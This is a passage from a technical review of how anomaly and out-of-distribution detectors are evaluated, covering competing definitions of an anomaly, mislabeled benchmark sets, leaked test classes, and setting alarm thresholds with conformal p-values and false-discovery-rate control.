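The threshold of 0.5 accounts for at least part of this. At that threshold, the refitted system had an FPR of about 2 percent. With a higher threshold, it might also have been the better of the two at 0.7 percent. Comparing both systems' TPRs at that lower FPR would show whether it was.

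These precisions also may not predict how precise the detectors would be in use. AIDE-PROGAN's FPR is based on only seven false alarms. The real and generated photographs had different JPEG compression settings, so a program could tell them apart from the file header alone. Singh and colleagues could not distinguish any detector's AUROC from chance on a second set of 80 screenshots.

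## Choosing the anomalies to test on

A TPR depends on which inputs the evaluator counted as anomalies. Researchers disagree about what should count, and some widely used test sets contain many images that are not anomalies under any definition.

### Three definitions of an anomaly

An input can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as separate axes. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a category the model never learned, such as bicycles. In covariate shift, the category is familiar but something else has changed, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night.

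Some researchers count only new classes as anomalies. *COOkeD* (2025) takes this view because a classifier should be able to handle familiar categories in unfamiliar conditions. Others count any input from a shifted source. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) propose instead that a detector should flag any input the deployed model gets wrong, whatever the reason.

Suppose a detector attached to an image classifier raises 100 alarms. The last three columns give the number of correct alarms under each definition:

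| Input that raised the alarm | Alarms | New class | Shifted source | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of an unknown class | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sketch of a known class, model wrong | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Sketch of a known class, model right | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Ordinary photograph, model wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary photograph, model right | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 80 | 73 |

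The precision is 30, 80 or 73 percent, although the alarms are the same.

Averly and Chao support their definition with two classifiers for ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One is an ordinary ResNet-50 network, and the other is a version of the same network from CLIP, which learned from a much more varied set of images. The detector uses the classifier's confidence in its top answer, with a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary photographs. Averly and Chao treat normal inputs as positive, so the last column below is one minus their false-positive rate:

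| Test images | Classifier | Accuracy | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 34.3% |
| Sketches | CLIP | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 28.4% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | CLIP | 60.6% | 7.7% |

If every shifted image counts as an anomaly, the last column is the TPR, and CLIP looks worse even though it classifies more of the images correctly. Under the model-error definition, the detector should not flag those correctly classified images. CLIP still does badly, because it misclassifies 39.4 percent of the renditions and the detector flags only 7.7 percent of all renditions, so the detector catches at most a fifth of the errors.

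Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a similar criticism in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Most papers on OOD detection give catching a classifier's mistakes as their goal, but then test whether the detector can tell one dataset from another. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape from a breed absent from its training data. It is clear whether the classifier labels the picture correctly, even though people could disagree about whether this ape is an outlier. The usual test also rewards a detector for accepting an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong. When they compared methods on corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes, the plain confidence baseline did best overall.

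The ranking of detectors can change with the definition even when the images stay the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1k. They took them from the larger collection that ImageNet-1k itself comes from, so that little except the class would differ. Averaged over 13 networks, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | New class | Model error |
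|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 |

Max-Logit uses the classifier's highest raw score, before conversion to probabilities. It was no better than confidence at recognising new classes. It had a small lead in the first column because it scored misclassified ordinary photographs as more normal. This helps under the new-class definition, but under the model-error definition those photographs are anomalies that the detector misses.

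Whether a detection counts as a false alarm depends on how anomalies are defined. At a threshold that caught 75 percent of the new-class images, Mahalanobis distance also flagged 59 percent of the ordinary photographs and 91.7 percent of the corrupted photographs that the classifier got right. The flagged corrupted photographs are false alarms under the new-class and model-error definitions, but correct detections if any shifted source counts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that detectors built on a trained classifier measure whether its features look atypical, which is not the same as whether the input comes from another distribution.

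The definition of an anomaly should depend on what an alarm triggers. Model error is the natural definition when an alarm sends a doubtful classification to a person, and new class is the natural definition when an alarm starts the collection of training data for a missing category. A monitor for a language model often has no single correct answer to check against, so it may have to use the shifted-source definition. Jaeger and colleagues accept that definition when there is no classifier whose errors the detector could predict.

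Evaluators who count inputs from shifted sources as anomalies still have to decide how large a shift must be. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. The definition of an anomaly also affects the base rate. If a classifier is right on 90 percent of ordinary photographs, the other 10 percent are anomalies under the model-error definition, even if the data contains nothing unusual.

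### Normal objects in anomaly sets

Test images can be mislabeled even when researchers agree on what counts as an anomaly. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the anomaly sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as an anomaly only if it showed no object from the 1,000 classes, and they left unclear images out of the count. Objects from those classes appeared in 59.5 percent of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 57.0 percent of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. The figure was 25.6 percent for Textures and 2.5 percent for a set of plants from iNaturalist.

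Some of these errors affect whole categories. Places has a class for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet-1k has one for hay. Others are incidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

The effect on the measured error is easy to calculate. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed when 5 percent of normal inputs raise an alarm. If a share c of the anomaly set is really normal, the detector misses a share m of the real anomalies, and a share a of the mislabelled images pass, then

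measured share missed = (1 − c) × m + c × a

With c = 57 percent, as in Species, a perfect detector can look worse than a mediocre one:

| Detector | Real anomalies missed | Mislabelled images that pass | Measured share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 95% | 54% |
| Mediocre | 20% | 60% | 43% |

When the mediocre detector fails to recognise a normal object and raises a false alarm, the alarm counts as a correct detection. If the mislabelled images score like other normal images, the perfect detector's AUROC is 0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.72. Its FPR95, with anomalies as the positive class, is even worse, at about 91 percent. To catch 95 percent of the set, it has to flag the 43 percent that are real anomalies and another 52 percent that are normal. That is 52/57 of the mislabelled images, so it flags the same share of normal inputs.

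Bitterwolf and colleagues observed this with real classifiers. One test image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1k class, but the background contains oranges, which belong to one. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the evaluation recorded a missed anomaly. A weaker one guessed squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it got credit for a detection.

Removing the mislabelled images from the Species sample reduced the share of images missed by 25.6 percentage points for the confidence baseline and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the share fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. The mislabelled images had therefore hidden about 7 points of the difference between the two detectors on each set. For one strong detector, more than 85 percent of the Species images it appeared to miss contained normal objects.

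The researchers then built a cleaner dataset, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. Removing ambiguous images makes the labels more reliable, but it may also make the test easier than live traffic, which includes ambiguous inputs.

NINCO includes 17 kinds of simple synthetic image that any good detector should catch, such as plain black or white frames. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector misses more than 10 percent of its images. Mahalanobis distance missed every black image on a ConvNeXt network, although it caught them all on another network. An average over natural photographs would not reveal this failure, which matters in practice because a camera fault or a covered lens can produce such frames.

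### How difficult clean anomalies are

Even after normal objects are removed from the anomaly set, a detector can succeed by recognising the source of the images if the anomalies and normal images come from different sources. Yang and colleagues tested this with OpenImage-O, an anomaly set from outside the ImageNet family, where a detector called ViM had an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.846 for the confidence baseline. On ImageNet-OOD, whose source is nearly the same as that of the normal images, both had an AUROC of 0.798.

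Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, took their anomalies from the ImageNet-1k validation set itself. An earlier project had relabelled its 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these, annotators had a language model's description, reverse image search results, the original label and the most similar ImageNet classes. Two annotators judged every image independently, and a third joined them to discuss disagreements. They accepted an image as an anomaly only if everyone agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet-1k's 1,000.

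That left 655 anomalies from 522 classes. Another 962 images showed normal objects, and 980 remained ambiguous. One of the anomalies is a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues use the same version of FPR95 as Bitterwolf and colleagues. They ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested, and reported the best detector for each anomaly set:

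| Anomaly set | Share missed at 5% FPR |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The miss rate for Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times that for NINCO. At a base rate of 1 percent, precision would be 14 percent for anomalies like those in NINCO and 7 percent for those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The 48.2 percent for ImageNet-1k-OOD is less informative because Bitterwolf and colleagues found normal objects in 32.1 percent of that set. By the formula above, even a perfect detector would appear to miss about 30 percent of it.

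No combination of model and detector brought FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k below 51 percent. The best results came from vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a written name. A detector called NegLabel gives such a model a list of names outside the 1,000 classes and flags images that match those names better than the class names. When a language model supplied about 20 similar names for each class, the best system missed 51.3 percent of the anomalies. Adding a general dictionary to the list lowered this only to 51.2 percent.

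When Rozumnyi and colleagues put the true names of the anomalies on the list instead, the best model missed only 6.0 percent. They conclude that the model can already tell these images apart and that the list of names is what limits its performance. But an operator would need to know in advance which anomalies were coming to write the complete list.

These images are difficult by construction, because each one had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. A miss rate above 51 percent on them is therefore a poor predictor of the miss rate in ordinary traffic, where many anomalies will be easier to detect. It is a better guide to how a detector will handle anomalies that closely resemble a known class, and it shows that a good result on NINCO isn't enough to predict performance on those anomalies.

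### A test class in the fitting data

A test can be invalid even with correct labels if the detector has already seen the anomalies. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that switches off parts of a language model, measures how the model's internal representation changes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance over those measurements. Its AUROC on a class of memos was 0.326, meaning that it usually ranked a memo as more normal than a normal document.

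The cause was that the benchmark labeled memos as unseen, although the model had trained on them and the reference set included them. The detector was therefore right to treat them as normal. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the model and refitted the detector, which raised the AUROC to 0.911. The AUROC of a plain Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations rose from 0.555 to 0.937, so the more elaborate detector was no improvement on the corrected test.

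In this leak, test anomalies were among the normal data, which is the reverse of the fault in Places and Species. An evaluator who holds out one class as the anomaly has to remove it from the model's training data, the reference set and the calibration set.

Balachandran also proposes a check for leaked classes that needs no retraining. A simple classifier trained with the correct labels can separate a leaked class almost perfectly, because the model learned that class, but detectors fitted only on normal data do badly. The check flags a test set when the classifier's AUROC is near 1 and the best of those detectors has an AUROC below 0.65. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean set-ups.

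The check flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, the pair with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. This was a false alarm, caused by how hard the two datasets are to tell apart. Leaks seem to be rare in standard pairs, so a flag is a reason to check how the split was built before discarding the result.

### Rankings that change with the deployment

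Even a clean test set gives results for only one kind of normal data and one model. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking of detectors holds in other settings. They ran seven detectors for vision-language models on 17 normal datasets, including everyday photographs, bird species, satellite images and line drawings. No detector was reliable on all of them. Every detector had an FPR95 of 89 percent or more on at least one dataset.

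The reversals occur because the detectors use different signals. MaxLogit measures how strongly an image matches its best class name, while MCM measures how far that match stands out from the others. MCM's signal is more useful on ImageNet, which has 1,000 names, but MaxLogit's is more useful on the bird dataset, where FPR95 was 2 percent for MaxLogit and 23 percent for MCM. Using outside names, as NegLabel does, is also unreliable. Compared with MCM, NegLabel lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits.

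Changing only the vision-language model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 comparisons, and most of the winning margins were too clear to be due to chance. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and repeating the evaluation whenever the normal data or the model changes. Operators can use a published ranking to choose which detectors to try, but they still need to test them on their own data.

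### Reporting by family and tuning without test anomalies

The simplest division to report is between near and far anomalies. *COOkeD* defines a near set as one that differs from the normal data only in its classes, and a far set as one that also differs in appearance, which makes it easier to detect. An average over both depends on how many of each the evaluator included. Jaeger and colleagues object that "near" is misleading, because a slightly blurred picture of a known class is even closer to the normal data, and these tests usually omit such pictures. Evaluators who count them as anomalies need to report their results in a separate row.

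*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats every corruption and every dataset as its own family, because the risks and remedies differ. An operator might be able to clean up a noisy image, but not one that shows an object of an unknown class. Bitterwolf and colleagues likewise ask for reports to include the distribution of results over classes and the individual figures. Their best detector on NINCO missed 98 percent of the Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions, and 84 percent of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

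Separate TPRs for each family also let readers calculate the overall TPR for their own mix of anomalies, by averaging the families' TPRs weighted by each family's share of all anomalies. In the jailbreak tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector caught 93.6 percent of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2 but 3.4 percent of Zulu attacks. Its overall TPR would be 85 percent if nine in ten attacks were AutoDAN and the rest Zulu, but 12 percent if the proportions were reversed.

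The test anomalies must not influence the detector. Averly and Chao left the tuned version of ODIN out of their main comparison because tuning it requires knowledge of the anomalies. The test anomalies can also influence less obvious choices, such as which layer to read, which detector to report and when to stop making changes. Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each anomaly set. This is a reasonable way to show that a benchmark is hard, because even this advantage did not bring the errors down, but it overestimates what one detector would achieve. They also set the size of NegLabel's dictionary to a value that worked better than the default on Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, though this hardly affects their best result.

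Tuning on some families of anomalies and testing on others is safer than splitting the anomalies at random, which puts the same families in both halves. If few families are available, the evaluator can tune on all but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each family. The results give some idea of how well the detector handles a kind of anomaly it was not tuned on.

A TPR holds only for the kinds of anomaly in the test sample. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts a system might meet. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that 655 images give a 95 percent margin of error below 3.9 points, but that margin covers only the chance of drawing different images of the same kind, not kinds of anomaly that nobody collected. If half of the anomalies in deployment belong to an untested family that the detector never flags, it will raise half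 as many true alarms as the test predicted and the same number of false alarms.

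## Setting the alarm threshold from normal data

Papers that propose a detector often leave the choice of threshold to the user. The algorithms in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, for instance, take the threshold τ as an input. The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms and misses are. Operators rarely know this, so most decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold from normal data alone.

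### When an alarm is worth its cost

For an input x, let the likelihood ratio L(x) be the probability of x among anomalies divided by its probability among normal inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is an anomaly are π/(1 − π) × L(x). Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost when

P(anomaly | x) × cost of a miss > P(normal | x) × cost of a false alarm

Dividing both sides by P(normal | x) turns the probabilities into odds, which gives the cost rule. Raise an alarm when

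L(x) > [(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The cost of a miss here means how much more is lost by missing an anomaly than by catching it, since responding to a real alarm also takes resources.

Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs are anomalies, a miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $10 of a reviewer's time. The rule then flags any input with a likelihood ratio above 999 × 10/5,000, or about 2. An input on that borderline has only a 1 in 501 chance of being an anomaly. The table applies several thresholds to a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 and equal-width bell curves, and adds a second case in which each false alarm costs $500:

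| FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Total cost at $10 per false alarm | Total cost at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | – | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 0.1% | 580 | 999 | 37% | $2.1 million | $2.6 million |
| 1% | 830 | 9,990 | 7.7% | $0.95 million | $5.8 million |
| 3.2% | 924 | 31,700 | 2.8% | $0.70 million | $16.2 million |

At $10 per false alarm, the rule selects the threshold in the last row. That threshold produces 34 false alarms for every real one, but it costs a third as much as the threshold with 37 percent precision. At $500 per false alarm, it would cost far more than having no detector, and even a threshold with an FPR of 1 percent would cost more. A detector pays for itself when its ratio of real to false alarms exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The break-even precision is 0.2 percent at $10 per false alarm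 and 9.1 percent at $500.

This calculation assumes that later false alarms do no more harm than earlier ones. If reviewers become careless after thousands of false alarms, they will also dismiss some real alarms, and the threshold that minimizes total harm will be stricter than the one the rule gives.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general rule for a detector attached to a classifier. They add r(x), the loss to expect from the classifier's answer if x is normal, and raise an alarm when

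r(x) + cost of a miss × [π / (1 − π)] × L(x) > cost of a false alarm

Setting r(x) to zero gives the simpler rule. The extra term matters when an alarm should also catch normal inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues required the detector to flag at least 80 percent of anomalies and at most 30 percent of normal inputs. (They treat normal inputs as positive, so these figures are converted.) With the likelihood ratio alone, the classifier was wrong on 15.7 percent of the normal inputs that passed. Adding the extra term reduced this to 13.3 percent, although the AUROC was 0.88 in both cases.

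### Why most operators set a budget instead

The cost rule depends on the base rate, the two costs and the likelihood ratio, and an operator may know none of them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits Chow with proposing cost-based rules of this kind in 1970 and notes that the cost of declining to answer is hard to define in some applications. One reason, according to Franc and colleagues, is that the costs often come in different physical units. A hospital, for example, would have to express a missed disease and an hour of a radiologist's time in the same unit.

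Computing the likelihood ratio requires the distribution of anomalies, but a Mahalanobis distance measures only how far an input lies from normal data. Even if the activations of normal inputs are Gaussian, ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio only under a special assumption, such as anomalies being equally likely everywhere in activation space.

A limit on the FPR avoids all three problems. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) recommends choosing a tolerated error rate according to the consequences of acting on a false alarm. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, similarly uses held-out normal data and a documented "false-exclusion budget" to set the boundary of the conditions in which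 a system may operate.

The budget often comes from the number of alarms that people can check, like Axelsson's limit of 100 false alarms a day. But every budget also implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. For the detector in the table, at a base rate of 0.1 percent, an FPR of 5 percent is the best choice only if a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is about 106 for an FPR of 1 percent and 9 for an FPR of 0.1 percent. An operator who knows the costs only roughly can use these ratios to spot a budget that is far too strict or too loose.

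### The quantile rule

Once the operator has chosen α, setting the threshold takes three steps:

1. Freeze the score. For the Mahalanobis detector, this fixes the layer, μ, Σ and any rescaling.
2. Score n fresh normal inputs that played no part in the first step.
3. Sort these scores and set τ to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

This is the threshold rule of split conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error guarantees to a model's outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the same rule for prediction intervals. With n = 200 and α = 5 percent, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 190.95, which rounds up to 191, so the threshold is the 191st smallest score and nine scores lie above it. The plain 95 percent quantile would be the 190th smallest score, with ten above it. Using n + 1 instead of n makes the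 guarantee exact.

If the required rank exceeds the number of calibration inputs, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 19 calibration inputs for a false-alarm limit of 5 percent, 99 for 1 percent, and 999 for 0.1 percent.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses separate normal images for each step in building a detector of adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool a classifier. It trains the detector's components on 40,000 normal images, uses another 5,000 to put the detector's two scores on a common scale, and then sets the threshold on 5,000 more.

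The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the n calibration scores and the score of a future normal input does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The assumption may fail when the calibration data come from last year and the inputs come from today, and adding more of last year's data would not correct the resulting error.

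The proof is short. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all n + 1 scores. Let k be the rank used for the threshold. The new input raises an alarm only if its score has one of the n + 1 − k ranks above k, so

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Ties can only make false alarms rarer, because an alarm requires a score strictly above τ. In the example, the probability of a false alarm is 10/201, or 4.98 percent.

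The proof holds whatever the score measures. The activations need not be Gaussian, and Σ can be a poor estimate, as long as the same scoring function is used for calibration and future inputs.

### Unlucky calibration sets

The 5 percent is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator draws only one and may use its threshold for months. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring inputs, the threshold will be too low and will cause too many false alarms every day.

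Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a known result to describe this variation. If scores have a continuous distribution and the inputs are independent, the true FPR of the threshold follows a Beta distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For each calibration score, some share of all normal inputs scores above it. These n shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold's FPR is the ℓ-th smallest share, so it follows the Beta distribution.

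For n = 200 and α = 5 percent, the FPR follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. About one calibration set in ten gives an FPR above 7 percent, and about one in twelve gives an FPR below 3 percent.

Yun and colleagues measured this variation directly. They repeatedly drew calibration samples of different sizes, set a threshold for an FPR of 5 percent each time and tested it on the same 5,000 normal images. The last column gives the standard deviation that the Beta distribution predicts:

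| Calibration images | Mean FPR | Standard deviation, measured | Standard deviation, Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 2.15 points |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 0.69 points |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 0.44 points |

The measured spread is smaller than predicted, most clearly in the last row. This is probably because all the samples came from one pool of 5,000 images, so large samples shared many of the same images. An operator who collects 2,500 new inputs should expect the larger, predicted spread.

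The standard deviation of the FPR, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(nα), so low targets need much more calibration data. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The standard deviation of the FPR is then as large as its mean, and about one calibration set in seven gives an FPR more than twice the target. Matching the relative precision of the first example, where nα was 10, would take 10,000 inputs.

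An operator who wants to guard against an unlucky calibration set can choose a higher rank. With 200 inputs, taking the 195th smallest score instead of the 191st keeps the FPR below 5 percent for about 94 percent of calibration sets. The average FPR falls to 3 percent, but the detector also catches fewer anomalies. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 whose normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, the TPR at the average FPR would fall from 75 to about 67 percent. The operator can then put a confidence bound on the FPR by testing the chosen threshold on separate normal inputs.

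### Conformal p-values

The quantile rule gives a yes or no at one value of α. A conformal p-value carries more information, because it records how an input's score compares with all the calibration scores:

p(x) = [1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)] / (n + 1)

If three of 200 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 2 percent. Bates and colleagues give anomalies low scores, so they count the calibration scores at or below the new one instead. Apart from ties, raising an alarm when p is at most α gives the same alarms as the quantile rule. The p-value puts every detector on the same scale, so a Mahalanobis distance of 70 on one model can be compared with a perplexity of 300 on another.

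A p-value of 2 percent means that a normal input would get a p-value this low at most 2 percent of the time, again on average over calibration sets. It does not mean that the input has a 98 percent chance of being an anomaly, because that chance also depends on the base rate.

Bates and colleagues describe the weakness of this average for a company that has paid for one expensive dataset. The guarantee covers many imaginary companies with different datasets, and some of them will have systematically invalid p-values. Bates and colleagues therefore construct calibration-conditional p-values. With a chosen probability of 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, these satisfy

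P(p ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t at once

To achieve this, they raise each ordinary p-value by an amount that depends on n and δ. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 10 percent, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 (about 1/n) to 0.0046 (4.6/n). Protecting only the smallest p-value would require 2.3/n, and the rest of the increase is needed to protect all of them together. A more familiar statistical bound, which adds the same amount to every p-value, would raise the smallest one to about 0.04, so no input could trigger an alarm at a stricter threshold.

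The same method gives an upper bound on the FPR at every threshold, so an operator can choose a threshold after seeing the whole curve without invalidating the bound. The rank adjustment in the previous example does not allow this, because its guarantee holds for only one value of α chosen in advance.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

A limit on the FPR does not limit the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on the base rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share, with a batch that raises no alarms counting as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it without knowing the base rate. It takes a batch of m inputs and a target γ, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest r for which

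r-th smallest p-value ≤ γ × r / m

It then flags those r inputs. If every input with a p-value of at most t raises an alarm, at most m × t normal inputs will do so on average. With r alarms, the estimated share that are false is m × t / r, and the procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below γ. In a batch of 10,000 with γ = 10 percent, 100 inputs can be flagged together if their p-values are all at most 0.001, but if only one input is flagged, its p-value must be at most 0.00001.

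Conformal p-values in one batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set has unusually low scores, every p-value in the batch is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below γ times the share of normal inputs. Other procedures are less robust. Fisher's test combines the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomalies. It should wrongly flag 5 percent of normal batches, but it flags about 20.5 percent when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set.

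Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on Shuttle, a standard dataset for anomaly detection, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 20 percent. In their example, 18 percent of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99 percent of the anomalies.

FDR control limits the share of false alarms only on average, so the share in one batch can be much higher than the target, as Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. They also show that the guarantee no longer holds if the user changes the target after seeing the results, for example by raising it from 5 to 10 percent because the first attempt found too little. They instead give an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms that holds with high probability at every threshold, so the user can choose a threshold after looking at the data.

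The FDR is an average over batches, which causes a further problem when many batches contain no anomalies. Every alarm in such a batch is false, so an FDR limit of 10 percent allows false alarms in one out of ten of these batches. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, prove that the procedure reaches this full rate when γ(n + 1)/m is a whole number. Suppose an operator tests one batch a day, and an anomaly appears on one day in ten and always raises an alarm. Over 100 days, there will be real alarms on 10 days and only false alarms on about 9 of the other 90. Close to half of all the alarms will be false, or more if several false alarms occur together, even though the FDR is within its 10 percent limit.

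The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it doesn't suit a detector that has to block messages on arrival. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) covers immediate decisions of this kind. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that online methods are more conservative in practice because they cannot use later p-values.

### How much normal data a rare anomaly requires

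Consider one anomaly among 10,000 inputs and a target FDR of 10 percent. To raise an alarm by itself, the anomaly needs a p-value of at most

0.10 × 1 / 10,000 = 1 / 100,000

An anomaly needs a p-value of about 0.00001 to raise an alarm alone. The smallest possible conformal p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs about 100,000 inputs. With fewer, even the most extreme score cannot raise an alarm alone. Calibration-conditional p-values with δ = 10 percent have a smallest value of 4.6/n, so they would need about 460,000 inputs.

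Bayes' rule gives almost the same requirement. A detector needs an FPR of about 1 in 90,000 to reach 90 percent precision, even if it detects every anomaly. An operator needs a very large sample of normal inputs to find a threshold that so few of them exceed.

Mary and Roquain give a general rule of thumb for the number of calibration inputs:

n ≈ m / (γ × number of detectable anomalies)

If the batch contains 10 detectable anomalies instead of one, 10,000 calibration inputs are enough, and if it contains 100, 1,000 are enough. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, express the same limit as a minimum number of alarms. The procedure flags either at least m/[(n + 1)γ] inputs together or none at all. With 999 calibration inputs and the same batch of 10,000, that minimum is 100.

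Splitting the batch into ten of 1,000 would reduce the calibration inputs needed to 10,000, but nine of the batches would contain no anomaly, and each of those could have a 10 percent chance of false alarms. The operator could then expect about one batch with only false alarms for each real anomaly.

One way to get smaller p-values without more data is to draw each one at random from the gap between two adjacent possible values. If an input scores above all 999 calibration inputs, its p-value becomes a random number between 0 and 0.001. It then has a 1 percent chance of falling below 1 in 100,000, however unusual the input is. Deng and Fu prove that one form of randomization keeps the FDR guarantee, but conclude that it does not generally replace a larger calibration sample.

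Another option is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and extend it beyond the highest one. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) tested this on datasets of well under 1,000 inputs. The standard methods made few or no detections on these datasets, while the smooth curve recovered much of the detection rate and kept the average FDR within its limit. Hennhöfer and colleagues include a similar option in their software but warn that it has no finite-sample guarantee.

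That warning matters for rare anomalies because the result depends on a part of the curve with almost no data. If normal scores follow a bell curve, about 1 in 100,000 lies more than 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. If they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about 1 in 740 does. An operator who assumes a bell curve when the scores follow the t distribution will get more than a hundred times as many false alarms as planned. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends a safer approach, which is to base the size of the calibration set on the smallest p-value the application needs.

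Such large sets are realistic in some fields. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies in telescope images with about 3.3 million candidates and a calibration sample of about the same size, taken from the images. A company with heavy traffic may also have 100,000 inputs, but it must be confident that they are normal. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, unfiltered traffic would include about ten anomalies. If those ten had the highest scores, an equally extreme new anomaly could get a p-value as high as 11 in 100,000, which is too high to raise an alarm on its own.

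### Missed anomalies

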